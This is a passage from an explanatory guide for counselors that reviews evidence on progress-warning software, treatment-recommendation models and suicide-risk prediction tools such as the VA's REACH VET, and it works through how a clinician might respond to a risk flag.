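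An OQ-45 warning means a client is behind most people who started at her level, while a Navigator warning means she is doing worse than similar people who got better. Neither warning means she will probably end therapy worse than she began. Schilling and colleagues classified 140 of 413 patients (34 percent) as not on track, far more than the 5 to 10 percent who usually deteriorate. Studies also define "treatment failure" differently. Among those in *A Scoping Review of Amenable Patient-Specific Predictors of Treatment Failure*, eleven defined it as too little improvement and ten as dropping out.

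### How often therapists see it coming

Counselors may need software to warn them when a client is getting worse, because therapists can miss it. *Progress Feedback and the OQ-System* (Lambert, 2015) describes a 2005 study by Hannan and colleagues that tested this. For three weeks, 20 trainees and 20 experienced therapists predicted after each session whether the client would end treatment worse than at the start. They knew that about 8 percent of clients deteriorate and how the researchers would measure it, but they couldn't see the clients' scores. Of 550 clients, 40 deteriorated. The therapists had predicted deterioration for only three clients and were right about one of them, whose therapist was a trainee.

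The software did far better at finding these clients, but published figures differ. Lambert reported 77 percent in 2007 and 90 percent (36 of 40) in 2015. The abstract of the original paper, *A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk* (2005), gives 85 percent by the third session and 100 percent by the end of treatment. De Wilde Brand, Clarke and Arntz (2022), in *The use of borderline personality disorder severity index-iv feedback*, report that 36 of the study's 492 clients deteriorated. The percentages would all fit if the software flagged 31 clients by the third session and 36 by the end, and some accounts divided by 36 and others by 40, but this is only a guess.

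None of these accounts gives the number of false alarms, which Lambert calls only "numerous." The therapists were right about 509 of the 550 clients, or 93 percent, because they almost never predicted deterioration. The software may well have been right less often overall, but it was more useful because it found the clients who needed attention, which the overall percentage does not show.

The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the therapists. They had to answer yes or no, and a therapist who thought a client had a 30 percent chance of getting worse would reasonably answer no. The software gave warnings at much lower probabilities. It also used early OQ-45 scores to predict later scores on the same questionnaire, which Lambert acknowledges as a limitation. But the therapists correctly noticed that 16 clients were worse at a particular session than at intake, and still did not take this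 as a sign of how treatment would end.

Lambert reports from several studies that the system typically flags about 88 percent of the clients who later deteriorate, and that about 20 percent of its flags are correct. If 80 of 1,000 clients were going to deteriorate, it would flag about 70 of them and about 280 clients who would not. A flag would then raise the probability of deterioration from 8 to 20 percent. With the invented values used earlier, that is above the threshold for asking the client about it but below the threshold for changing her treatment. The absence of a flag is more conclusive, since about 98 percent of clients who are never flagged do not deteriorate.

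Warnings for younger clients have also held up fairly well on new cases. In *Identifying youth at risk for treatment*, Warren, Nelson and Burlingame (2009) built a warning system from half of their 363 child and adolescent cases, using questionnaires completed by parents or guardians. It caught 71 percent of the treatment failures in the other half, which is still far better than the one in 40 that the therapists caught, but it missed more than a quarter.

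Therapists also seem to miss many declines that have already happened. Hatfield, McCullough and colleagues (2010), in *Do we Know When our Clients Get Worse?*, examined therapists' notes at a university counseling center where clients filled in the OQ-45 but therapists got no warnings. They selected 70 sessions at which a client's score was at least 14 points worse than at intake. Only 15 of the notes recorded a decline, and six others included the score. Forty-one did not mention the client's progress at all. Even when the score had worsened by 30 points or more since the previous session, only 13 of 41 notes recorded that the client was worse. A therapist can notice a decline without writing it down, so these figures probably overstate how many declines therapists miss. But most therapists who noticed such a large change would probably have recorded it.

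### How much warnings help

In five early controlled studies that Lambert summarizes, 20 percent of clients who were not on track deteriorated when their therapists received no warnings. The rate was 15 percent when therapists received warnings and 8 percent when they also received clinical support tools, which consist of a questionnaire about likely obstacles, a decision tree and a list of possible responses. Feedback made little difference to the final results of clients who were on track.

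Later research suggests smaller benefits. Lutz and colleagues report that the most comprehensive meta-analyses, including a 2021 analysis by de Jong and colleagues, found an average effect of d = 0.14 to 0.15 for monitoring with feedback compared with usual treatment. The effect for clients at risk of treatment failure was 0.17 to 0.29. The measure d is the difference between two groups' average outcomes in standard deviations. At an effect of 0.15, a client whose counselor receives feedback has about a 54 percent chance of doing better than a client whose counselor does not. At 0.29, the chance is about 58 percent.

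The early studies found effects of 0.34 to 0.92 for not-on-track clients, several times the more recent estimates. Most of these studies came from a single clinic, where the system's developers were testing it. Lambert also discloses that he is a partner in the company that sells the OQ-45 software. A counselor choosing a system today should expect effects closer to the recent estimates, although neither fact makes the early results wrong.

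Even the smaller benefit is open to dispute. In *Routine Outcome Monitoring and Clinical Feedback in Psychotherapy*, McAleavey, de Jong and colleagues (2024) note that a review by Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, found too little evidence to support this kind of feedback. They conclude that it does help on average, but warn that many of the studies are small or of low quality. They also stress that handing out questionnaires does not improve therapy unless counselors look at the results, know how to interpret them and have time to respond.

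The case for using warnings is still reasonably good, because few other changes a counselor could make cost so little. Lutz and colleagues describe a trial with 2,233 participants in England's public therapy service, in which feedback added about £15 per case, a difference that was not statistically significant. About 8 percent more patients had reliably improved by the end of treatment, although achieving this result takes more than buying a subscription.

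Even fairly inaccurate predictions have helped in practice. *Clinically sufficient classification accuracy and key predictors of treatment failure* examines an algorithm that had helped improve online therapy for insomnia by identifying patients whose treatment needed adapting. The algorithm's balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was only 67 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing, but that was enough for a response as mild as extra help.

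### The trial of the Trier Treatment Navigator

Besides giving warnings, the Navigator recommends how to begin treatment. It compares how similar patients fared when their therapists focused on solving problems, on strengthening motivation, or on a mix of both. The therapist sees which strategy seems most promising for the first ten sessions, but can overrule the recommendation.

Lutz and colleagues describe a randomized trial of the system with 538 therapist-patient pairs. The therapist had access to the Navigator in 335 pairs and did not in the other 203. Patients whose therapists followed the recommended strategy in the first ten sessions had better outcomes, with an effect size of about 0.3. But the trial found no main effect of feedback, and so no evidence that access to the system improved patients' average outcomes.

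These results are compatible because the researchers randomized access to the Navigator, while therapists decided whether to follow it. Suppose it recommends problem-solving for a client who then arrives late every week and doubts that therapy can help her. Her therapist may sensibly work on her motivation instead. The researchers would count this as not following the recommendation, and the client might do badly because of her existing doubts. Clients whose therapists followed the recommendations would then seem to benefit from them even if the recommendations had no effect.

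The bias could also make following the recommendation look less helpful than it is. If therapists overrule the Navigator mainly when they have important information that it lacks, some of their patients will do well because of the override. Only a trial that randomly assigns patients to the recommended strategy or another one could show how much the recommendation itself contributes. The figure of 0.3 is a reason to run such a trial, but counselors should not expect that much improvement from following the software.

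The lack of a main effect does not show that the Navigator is useless either. Access to the recommendation can help only if it leads more therapists to use the recommended strategy. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40 percent would have used it anyway and access raises this to 60 percent. Even if following the recommendation really adds 0.3, the average benefit of access would be 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.06. With 335 and 203 pairs, the margin of error for the difference between the groups is roughly ±0.17, so the trial could easily have missed a benefit of 0.06, or even the 0.15 found in the meta-analyses. The same therapists also treated patients in both groups, so what they learned from the Navigator may have helped patients in the comparison group too.

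Therapists' attitudes seemed to matter a good deal. Patients had better outcomes when their therapists were more aware of their symptoms and had more confidence in the feedback. The relation between feedback and outcome also depended on how useful the therapist found the feedback. These attitudes were not randomized, and therapists may have rated the feedback useful because a case was going well. Still, a clinic will probably get little from a system its counselors distrust.

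### Why treatment recommendations weaken under stricter tests

Other models recommend a whole treatment instead of a strategy for the first sessions. Researchers usually test such a model by comparing former patients who happened to receive the treatment it would have recommended with those who received something else. Lutz and colleagues summarize four models that they helped develop or test. The numbers in brackets are 95 percent confidence intervals.

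| Treatments the model chose between | Patients in the test | Effect of receiving the recommended treatment | Effect for the strongest recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two treatments for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) in the UK | The same 317 used to develop it | 0.40 [0.13, 0.67] | – |
| Three treatments for PTSD in the Netherlands | The same 149 used to develop it | 0.47 [0.13, 0.82] | – |
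| Cognitive behavioral or psychodynamic therapy in Germany | 413 held back from a sample of 1,379 | 0.09 [−0.11, 0.28] | 0.33 [0.06, 0.61] |
| Cognitive behavioral or person-centered experiential therapy for depression in the UK | 255 from an independent sample in routine care | 0.21 [0.00, 0.43] | 0.38 [0.11, 0.64] |

The largest effects come from the weakest tests, in which researchers tested a model on the same patients whose data they used to build it. A model can pick up accidental patterns in those data. If three patients who slept badly happened to do well with one treatment, the model may recommend it to poor sleepers even though sleep makes no difference. Testing on new patients keeps these patterns from inflating the results, because they do not recur. However, the four models covered different treatments and disorders, and their confidence intervals overlap, so the table does not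 show exactly how much of the difference in effects is due to stricter testing.

The last column suggests that a counselor should consider how strong a recommendation is. In the German test, the effect was 0.33 for the half of patients with the strongest recommendations but 0.09 across all patients. This implies an average effect of around −0.15 for the other half. That could easily be chance, but it gives no support for following weak recommendations. The counselor therefore needs to see how large a difference the model predicts between the treatments, as well as which one it recommends.

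When the model predicts little difference between treatments, the client's preference is a better basis for choosing, and following it also protects the agreement between counselor and client on tasks. A strong recommendation deserves a proper discussion with the client, though the evidence for it still comes from patients whose treatment was not chosen using the model. If the client has already had the recommended treatment twice without success, that could easily outweigh a predicted advantage of a third of a standard deviation.

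### Deciding how much treatment a client needs

Predicting who needs more intensive treatment may be easier than predicting which type of therapy will suit someone. In one study that Lutz and colleagues describe, patients with a poor prognosis did better with cognitive behavioral therapy than with a less intensive treatment, while patients with a good prognosis did equally well with either. A clinic could use such predictions to reserve scarce therapy hours for the people who benefit from them.

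Many clinics use stepped care, in which most clients start with a brief treatment such as guided self-help and move on to more intensive therapy if it fails. A client with severe problems may therefore spend weeks in a treatment that was unlikely to help. Stratified care tries to identify such clients at the start. McAleavey and colleagues describe a trial of this approach by Delgadillo and colleagues, with 950 patients at several sites in England. Machine-learning models used patients' own answers to identify "complex" cases for more intensive treatment, and this was more effective and more cost-effective than stepped care.

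This is stronger evidence than the 0.3 from the Navigator trial because the researchers randomized the method of choosing treatment, although by group rather than by patient. They did not have to compare patients whose therapists chose to follow the advice with patients whose therapists did not. The result supports the procedure as a whole, but not necessarily each prediction. If the models sent more people to intensive therapy, some of the benefit could have come from the additional treatment. The usual stepped care relied on a simple rule based on limited patient data, so it may not have been a strong comparison. A private practice with only one level of treatment would have little use for such a model.

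Other trials have not yet shown whether such prediction tools help. *Study protocol for a triple-blind randomised controlled trial* describes a test of the Swedish prediction model mentioned earlier but, as a protocol, reports no results. Therapists in the trial still followed the clinic's normal safety routines and reported rapid deterioration at weekly supervision, so they did not have to rely on the tool to notice it.

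*Randomized controlled trial on feedback-informed internet-delivered psychodynamic therapy for adolescents with depression* reports a study that did not recruit enough participants. The algorithm's developers had trained it on 207 patients and set aside 54 for testing. In the full sample, 37 percent of patients did not respond to treatment, so the test group would have included only about 20 non-responders. Missing two more or two fewer of them would change the sensitivity by 10 percentage points, so even a good result would have been imprecise.

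### What to do after a warning

Therapists do not always respond to a decline as they say they would. Hatfield and colleagues asked 36 psychologists what they usually do when a client gets worse, and 11 said they discuss the deterioration. But of the 21 notes from the counseling center that recorded a decline or included the score, only one mentioned exploring the deterioration, and none mentioned discussing the alliance. Five recorded a referral for medication, and five said treatment would continue as before. The notes were not written by the psychologists surveyed, and notes leave things out, but it makes sense to decide on a routine for responding before the first warning arrives.

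The counselor in the opening case should start with the questionnaire itself. He can look for blanks, see which answers changed, and check whether one very bad week explains the score. An answer about suicide needs attention the same day, whatever else he finds. He can also consider how the client fills in the form, since McAleavey and colleagues report that some patients adjust their answers to influence their treatment or the impression they make. A higher score may also mean she now trusts him enough to answer more honestly.

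Clients can also get tired of questionnaires. De Wilde Brand and colleagues interviewed ten patients at a Dutch clinic for personality disorders, and one said that after a while you know the forms so well that "you can dream them". But regular assessment can reveal problems that therapy has missed. Another patient had never discussed his self-injury in sessions, and his therapist learned about it from a structured interview about symptoms. So a counselor shouldn't dismiss an unexpected answer just because the client hasn't mentioned the problem before.

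If the score seems plausible, the counselor's next step is to find out what is hindering the client's progress. Lambert's support tools include the Assessment for Signal Clients, a 40-item questionnaire about the alliance, motivation, social support and stressful life events. It gives the counselor more to act on than the warning does. A low rating for "My therapist seems glad to see me", for example, suggests something the counselor can change at the start of the next session. According to Lambert, about a third of off-track clients have problems with the alliance or motivation, a third with support or life events, and a third in all four areas.

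The questionnaire's decision tree starts with the alliance, but Schilling and colleagues found that alliance scores did not predict which patients would go off track. The significant predictors were life events, motivation, and the combined category of suicidality and risky behavior. At the sixth session, 14 percent of patients in the not-on-track group had critical scores for life events, compared with 5 percent of the others. The result for suicidality is less certain because one of the suicide questions also counted toward the symptom score that triggered the warning.

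The counselor still needs to consider the alliance. Hardly any patients in either group gave it a critical rating, which may mean that most relationships were good or that patients were reluctant to criticize their therapists. It seems best to ask first about recent events, which are easy to talk about and often informative, and then about the therapy itself. "Is there anything we do here that isn't helping?" is easier for a patient to answer than whether she trusts her counselor.

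A problem that comes up in this conversation may not be the cause of the decline. In Schilling and colleagues' sample, 74 percent of patients who were not on track had a critical score in at least one area, but so did 53 percent of those who were on track. If the client says that she has few friends, the counselor should ask whether this has changed recently. If she has had few friends for ten years, that can't by itself explain why she got worse in March, though it may have made a recent setback harder to bear.

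The counselor and client can then agree on a change that fits the problem. If she no longer knows what she is working toward, they may need to revisit her goals before trying a new technique. If she has just separated from her husband, more frequent sessions for a month may help more than a different method. Schilling and colleagues point out that continuing with the original plan can also be right after a stressful event. Keeping the plan is a reasonable response to a warning as long as they have considered the alternatives.

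Showing the client the graph may help, though the evidence is mixed. In one study that Lambert summarizes, giving written feedback directly to clients improved outcomes dramatically, but it made no difference when researchers tried to repeat the result. A client who likes to see her progress may find the graph useful, while another may see it as a bad school report. The counselor can describe the graph and let the client decide whether to look.

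They should also set a date to review the decision and agree on what they will look for. Three or four sessions are enough to see whether the decline has stopped, but usually too few to expect recovery. In *Patient-focused research* (2001), which analyzed data from more than 10,000 patients, half needed 21 sessions to reach clinically significant improvement. If the client expects to feel well again by the review, she may give up on a change that is starting to work.

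A score may improve by the review even if the change did not help, because warnings tend to appear when a score is unusually high and the next score is often lower anyway. In Lambert's studies, even clients whose therapists received no warnings improved somewhat after the point where the system would have flagged them, though on average they still ended slightly worse than they started. The Navigator allows for this by counting a patient as back on track only when the score has fallen below the boundary and the improvement since the first warning is larger than measurement error would explain.

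The depressed client may say that her bad weeks began when she started talking about her father, and that she wants to continue. She and the counselor could agree to keep discussing him but spend the last ten minutes of each session planning the days ahead. They could then review her scores after three sessions. If her scores are still well above the expected course and she has started missing work, the counselor has good reason to suggest a different approach or discuss the case with a supervisor.

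## Acting on suicide-risk flags

Suicide is much rarer than deterioration in therapy, so a suicide-risk flag is more likely than a progress warning to be a false alarm. The counselor may still need to respond faster to it, because the client could die before the next session. Counselors in large health systems are the most likely to receive these flags, since most models use electronic health records.

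### What the models use and what they predict

The best-known model belongs to the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which launched its REACH VET program in 2017. Each month, software estimates every VA patient's suicide risk from the health record. The original model used 61 variables. According to Government Executive's *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025), they included recent suicide attempts, certain medications, emergency visits, and diagnoses such as depression. The program flags the 0.1 percent of patients with the highest estimated risk at each facility. A coordinator alerts each flagged patient's clinician, who reviews the treatment and contacts the patient.

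Other models use different information or predict a different event. In *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model*, Walsh, Johnson and colleagues (2021) tested a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that predicts suicide attempts within 30 days. *Prediction of Suicide Attempts Using Clinician Assessment, Patient Self-report* combines health records with patients' survey answers. Some newer tools analyze written text. One searches notes from the VA's trauma clinics for signs of suicidal thoughts.

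Few published figures apply to software that scores a client's messages or session transcripts. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies, and most of the data came from health records, insurance claims and registries. A score based on health records can't reflect what a client told a friend or a chatbot last night.

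A suicide-risk model may predict suicidal thoughts, attempts or deaths. *Predictive Modeling of Suicidal Ideation in US Veterans* (2026), for example, is about suicidal thoughts. The difference matters because many more people think about suicide than attempt it, and many more attempt it than die by it.

### How often the flags are right

Most suicide models rank people by risk fairly well, but most of the people they flag do not go on to attempt suicide. *Developing a risk prediction model for death at first suicide attempt* summarizes an earlier review of models from five countries. Overall accuracy was good, at 0.80 or more for most models, but the models' accuracy in predicting future events was 0.01 or less, meaning that at most about one flag in 100 was correct.

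Spittal and colleagues found higher values in their newer review. In studies that followed patients over time, the positive predictive value was 6 percent for suicide and 17 percent for self-harm treated in hospital, assuming one-year rates of these events. Even these figures may be optimistic. When a study reported several periods, the reviewers used the longest, which favors the model because more events occur over a longer time. They also judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias.

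The table shows how much the figures vary. In *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET suicide prediction*, Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025) applied the original VA model to patient records from five months of 2018. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors does not improve health records-based suicide* covers visits to mental health specialists. The figures for veterans discharged from psychiatric hospitals come from *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization*. The last row comes from the model that added a patient survey.

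| Patients | Event and period | Who gets a flag | Flags that are right | Events among flagged patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All VA patients | Suicide, 30 days | Top 0.1% | 0.05% | 2% |
| All VA patients | Suicide or attempt, 30 days | Top 0.1% | 5% | 15% |
| Mental health specialty visits | Attempt, 90 days | Top 1% | 11% | 18% |
| Veterans after psychiatric hospitalization | Suicide, 7 days | Top 5% | 0.2% | 41% |
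| Veterans after psychiatric hospitalization | Suicide, 180 days | Top 5% | 1.6% | 45% |
| Patients who also answered a survey | Attempt, 1 month | Cut-off set to find two thirds of attempts | About 30% | 67% |

Patients flagged by the VA model were about 19 times as likely to die by suicide as other patients. Only three or four of the 6,276 patients it flagged in an average month died by suicide within 30 days. But about 180 VA patients died by suicide each month, so even a list of 6,300 patients that included all of them would have been right less than 3 percent of the time. The low hit rate should worry a counselor less than the fact that 98 percent of the deaths were among patients without a flag.

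In the last row, the rate of attempts in the whole sample was already nearly 15 percent, so a flag roughly doubled the probability of an attempt, to 30 percent. More elaborate models may not help much. For the mental health visits, adding detailed data on the timing of events and combining three models raised the positive predictive value from 10.4 to 11.1 percent.

Researchers disagree about what to conclude from such figures. Spittal and colleagues consider the models no better than the older risk scales and too inaccurate for screening patients or deciding who gets treatment. They recommend a needs assessment and effective aftercare for every patient a hospital treats for self-harm. Seyedsalehi and colleagues view the models more favorably because they found five that performed well on new patients, including two that also gave adequately calibrated probabilities. They argue that services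 with limited resources have to judge risk somehow, and that clinicians now rely on subjective judgment alone.

The disagreement is partly about scale. A counselor with 25 clients can ask all of them about suicidal thoughts, so a flag is mainly a reminder. The VA can't have a clinician call six million people every month, so it needs some way to choose whom to call. Neither review gives a counselor a good reason to withhold care from a client with a low score.

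### Accuracy for different groups

Suicide models may be less accurate for some racial and ethnic groups. *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction* reports lower sensitivity and positive predictive value for Black patients than for white patients, and lower results on all measures for Hispanic patients. In some tests, the model predicted none of the attempts by Black patients. But one test group included only one Black patient who had attempted suicide, and another included 12, so the size of the gap is very uncertain.

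The two models that researchers tested in a mostly American Indian population show how such a gap can stay hidden. According to *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population*, the earlier validation study of one model reported no American Indian or Alaska Native patients. American Indian patients made only about 1 percent of the 3.4 million visits in the other model's validation data, so good results in either sample are almost no evidence of how well the models work for this group.

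Developers also affect a model's fairness when they choose its variables. Military Times' *Veteran suicide prevention algorithm favors men, investigation finds* (2024) reports that the original VA model gave extra weight to veterans who were "divorced and male" or "widowed and male" but to no group of women. The model also left out military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence, both linked to suicide among female veterans. A VA official explained that sexual trauma was not among the strongest predictors. That may have been true of VA patients overall, most of whom are men, but still a poor reason to leave it out for women.

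The VA replaced the model with REACH VET 2.0 in June 2025. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) reports that the new version includes sexual trauma and partner violence and no longer uses race or ethnicity. Removing race does not guarantee equal accuracy, because other variables may predict suicide better in one group than in another. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* says the new model, which has 650 predictors, performs equitably across demographic groups, but gives no supporting figures.

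### Whether flags change what clinicians do

A flag can help only if somebody notices it and responds. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of displaying flags at three types of neurology clinic at Vanderbilt. These clinics did not routinely screen everyone for suicide risk, although some neurological diseases increase it. The model calculated each patient's risk at check-in. The trial included patients with at least a 2 percent risk of attempting suicide within 30 days, who accounted for 596 of 7,732 visits.

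For about half of these visits, chosen at random, a pop-up interrupted the clinician. For the rest, the clinician saw only a line about elevated risk in a side panel of the patient's record.

| | Pop-up window (289 visits) | Side panel only (307 visits) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician chose to assess suicide risk | 42% | 4% |
| Clinician documented an assessment | 22% | 4% |

Clinicians had documented assessments at 8 percent of visits by similar patients a year earlier. The pop-up therefore seems to have led to more assessments, while the side panel had little or no effect. But almost half of the clinicians who chose to assess a patient after seeing the pop-up documented no assessment. Some may have assessed the patient without recording it, and others may have clicked the button without doing an assessment.

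The trial was too small to show whether the pop-up prevented any suicide attempts. The records showed no attempts in either group during the following 30 days, although the average predicted risk of about 3.4 percent implied around 20 after 596 visits. The extra assessments don't explain the difference, since clinicians rarely assessed patients in the side-panel group and no attempts followed there either. Patients may have received treatment elsewhere, but the model probably overestimated risk in these clinics. In 2021, Walsh and colleagues had warned that its performance differed between clinical settings and that hospitals should recalibrate it before using it in a new one.

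Neurologists may also have had more room to improve than counselors, who should already be asking about suicide. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial to evaluate implementation* describes a more relevant trial among behavioral health patients in three large health systems, but it is a protocol and has no results.

### Whether outreach prevents suicidal behavior

REACH VET has the most evidence on what happens after a flag. In *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021) compared flagged patients with patients the same model would have flagged before the program existed. Comparing flagged patients before and after the flag would not have been enough, because the model selects people during a crisis and many would have improved anyway. The researchers also included patients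 just below the cut-off in both periods, which helps separate the program's effect from other changes at the VA.

For example, once the program was running, the share of flagged patients with a documented suicide attempt was 10 percentage points lower in the six months after the flag than in the six months before it. The share fell by 4 points among patients just below the cut-off, so flagged patients improved by 6 points more. In the years before the program, the corresponding falls were 7 and 3 points, a difference of 4. The program may therefore account for a fall of 2 points (6 minus 4). Adjusting for age and sex increased this estimate to 5 points.

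The adjustment changed the estimate a great deal, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Patients were not randomly assigned to the program, and trends in attempts differed slightly between the groups before anyone was flagged. Still, the evaluation suggests that outreach prevented some nonfatal attempts. The program was also associated with more completed appointments, fewer missed ones and fewer psychiatric admissions.

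The program also increased the number of new safety plans, which are short written plans, made with the patient, for recognizing a crisis and getting through it. Among flagged patients who had not had a plan in the previous two years, 17 percent received one within six months, compared with 13 percent of similar patients before the program. Clinicians tried to contact 43 percent of flagged patients in March 2017 and 86 percent in December 2018.

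Neither this evaluation nor the latest one detected an effect on deaths. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, followed patients for up to 24 months and estimated the suicide rate with the program at 0.92 times the rate expected without it. The 95 percent confidence interval, 0.68 to 1.24, is compatible with anything from a reduction of about a third to an increase of about a quarter. Detecting a 10 percent reduction over one year would take about 1.4 million patients, more than five times as many as the study included.

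The evaluations support the claim that flags followed by outreach lead to more contact with patients and probably to fewer documented suicide attempts. They don't support the stronger claim that David Shulkin, who led the VA when the program began, made to Government Executive, that research showed the program was saving lives. Both evaluations covered the original model, so version 2.0 may have different effects.

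### Why a low score cannot cancel a concern

A high suicide-risk score can be enough reason for a counselor to ask a client about suicide promptly and directly, but a low score alone does not justify disregarding what the client says or what worries the counselor.

Spittal and colleagues' pooled figures support this rule. A flag multiplied the odds of self-harm by about 9, while the absence of a flag multiplied them by only about 0.6. Suppose a client says that his children would be better off without him, and the counselor puts his chance of self-harm in the coming year at 20 percent. The absence of a flag would lower this to about 13 percent, still far too high to skip the conversation.

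At the one-year suicide rate of 0.7 percent that Spittal and colleagues used, someone who called every patient low-risk, without using any model, would be right 99.3 percent of the time. Vendors may still describe low scores as very reliable because about 99 percent of people with low scores do not die by suicide.

A client's statement may also be newer than the data. If he first thought about suicide after losing his job on Monday, a score based on last month's records can't reflect that. It also can't reflect a counselor's observation that he has recently begun to give away things he loves.

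A client's denial of suicidal thoughts also has limits as evidence. McCarthy reports in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention* that 72 percent of the suicides in a group of VA patients occurred among those who had denied suicidal thoughts on a depression questionnaire. Some may have concealed their thoughts, while others may not have had any until later. In the three health systems planning a trial, the usual procedure may end when a patient denies such thoughts on a questionnaire. A flag would give the counselor a reason to ask again in person. Walsh and colleagues cite research in which a statistical model combined with face-to-face screening performed better than either alone.

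One objection to this rule is that if high scores add to concern and low scores never reduce it, a clinic that keeps adding tools will have more and more clients to assess. The clinic can respond by using low scores for decisions with little at stake. If ten clients are due for a routine check-in and nobody is worried about any of them, it is reasonable to call those with higher scores first, as long as all ten are called.

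Spittal and colleagues object more generally that focusing on risk scores can falsely reassure clinicians and distract them from basic care. They cite patients who complained that impersonal tick boxes had replaced a proper assessment. A counselor who asks about suicide because a screen flagged a risk, records the answer and moves on has done very little to help the client.

### What false alarms cost

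Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore warnings after receiving too many, especially if most are false. The Vanderbilt trial can't show how much alert fatigue these flags would cause, because each clinician received on average only about four pop-ups in six months. Clinicians assessed 42 percent of patients after these rare pop-ups, but they may assess far fewer if pop-ups become frequent. Side panels are less annoying, and clinicians prefer them, but in this trial they were easy to overlook.

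Clinics can reduce alert fatigue by raising the cut-off, but they will then miss more people at risk. They can also avoid repeating a flag each month when the counselor has recently assessed the client and nothing has changed. Outreach also takes staff, and some VA coordinators told Government Executive that large caseloads and small teams made it hard to follow up with veterans who did not respond.

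Acting on a flag can also harm the client. A woman who sought help with her marriage may feel that a call about suicide labels her as mentally ill, and a client who once attempted suicide may feel that people will always define her by it. If the counselor interrogates a client or threatens hospitalization, the client may deny suicidal thoughts the next time she is asked. The counselor would then lose her honest answers, which are more useful than the score. Neither the Vanderbilt trial nor the VA evaluations measured whether flags made patients less open. That possibility is a reason to keep the first question short and to respond calmly to the answer.

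Even so, many false alarms may be acceptable when the response is only a safety plan and follow-up calls. The original VA model's flags were correct about 5 percent of the time for attempts and deaths combined, far above the 0.8 percent minimum for attempts in the economic study mentioned earlier. For deaths alone, Seyedsalehi and Fazel give the minimum as 0.07 percent, and the model falls just short of it. The comparison is rough because the economic study concerned primary care and counted costs but not damage to trust.

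### Working through a flag

Suppose a 52-year-old man sees a counselor at a hospital clinic for insomnia and low mood after his divorce. Software flags him as having a 3 percent risk of attempting suicide within 30 days. Three weeks ago, he marked "not at all" on a question about suicidal thoughts. His next appointment is in nine days.

The counselor first looks for the reason for the flag. The client's record shows an emergency visit last Thursday that he hasn't mentioned. Because this is a recent change, she calls him the same day and checks that he can talk privately. If the flag reflected only an attempt four years ago that they had already discussed, and nothing else worried her, she could raise it at the next session.

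She also has to explain why she is calling. The VA doesn't script these conversations, but its director of suicide prevention suggested to Government Executive that clinicians tell veterans they have "been identified as being at elevated risk for suicide". This is honest, but a client could hear it as a verdict. The counselor could say: "The clinic uses software that checks medical records for people who might need a call, and it picked out your name. Most people it picks never attempt suicide, and I can't tell from software what you're thinking, so I wanted to ask you. I also saw that you were in the emergency room last week. How have things been since then?"

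After listening to his answer, she asks directly, "Have you had any thoughts of killing yourself?" A vague question about "feeling safe" would be easier to ask, but he could avoid it more easily. If he says yes, she asks when the thoughts began, how often they come, whether he intends to act on them, and whether he has made a plan or preparations. She also asks about past attempts, whether he has easy access to anything he might use to harm himself, and what has kept him from acting.

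The counselor can't tell from any single answer how much danger the client is in. In *Suicide risk evaluations and suicide in the Veterans Health Administration* (2025), patients who had suicidal thoughts, had prepared for an attempt, or had been in a psychiatric hospital had a suicide rate about 55 to 70 percent higher over the next year than patients who had not. These differences are modest, so the counselor needs to consider the rest of the client's situation too. Spittal and colleagues recommend considering the person's history, problems that could change, upcoming events such as an anniversary or a court date, and sources of support. For this client, the final divorce hearing could matter more than anything in his medical record.

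Her next step depends on what he tells her:

- He may say that he went to the hospital with chest pains that turned out to be a panic attack, and that he has had no thoughts of suicide. If this fits the record and what she knows of him, she can stop asking. She tells him how to reach a crisis line, which is 988 in the United States, and asks again at the next session.
- He may have thoughts of suicide but no intention of acting on them. They should make a safety plan during the same conversation. It lists the signs that a crisis is coming, things he can do, people he can call, emergency contacts, and ways to make his home safer. She also moves his appointment forward and arranges to call him in a day or two.
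- He may intend to act, have made preparations, or be unable to say how he would get through the night. He then needs an emergency evaluation that day. She stays on the line while they arrange it, with his cooperation if at all possible.

The counselor should consult a supervisor or colleague when she can't tell how immediate the danger is, or when the client's account doesn't match the record. If the emergency doctors wrote that he had talked about dying, she should not rely only on his "no" on the phone. She may also need to talk to whoever prescribes his medication. She should consult someone before doing anything against his wishes if there is time, but she should not delay emergency help to do so.

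The 3 percent score by itself can't justify calling his former wife or trying to have him admitted against his will. Even if the score is accurate, 97 of every 100 people with that score will not attempt suicide in the next 30 days. By the reasoning behind the action threshold, forced admission would be worthwhile only if it worked and its benefit to each person who would have attempted suicide was more than 32 times its harm to each person who would not.

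These steps need grounds specific to him, such as a stated intention, preparations, or a refusal of all help while in immediate danger. They must also meet the legal conditions where the counselor practices. He can respond to those grounds by explaining what he meant or agreeing to a safer arrangement, but he can't rebut a score calculated from the records of people like him. Acting on the score alone could also make later scores less meaningful. The original VA model included psychiatric discharges among its predictors. With a similar model, an admission caused by the score could raise his next score, even if he had never been suicidal.

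## Using AI feedback on sessions and AI suggestions about cases

Progress flags and suicide-risk scores mostly come from questionnaires and health records. Session-scoring software, AI scribes and general chatbots instead use the conversation or a counselor's description of it. Counselors can't check these tools' outputs the way they can check a forecast, because no later event will show whether a reply was empathic.

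### How a recording becomes a score

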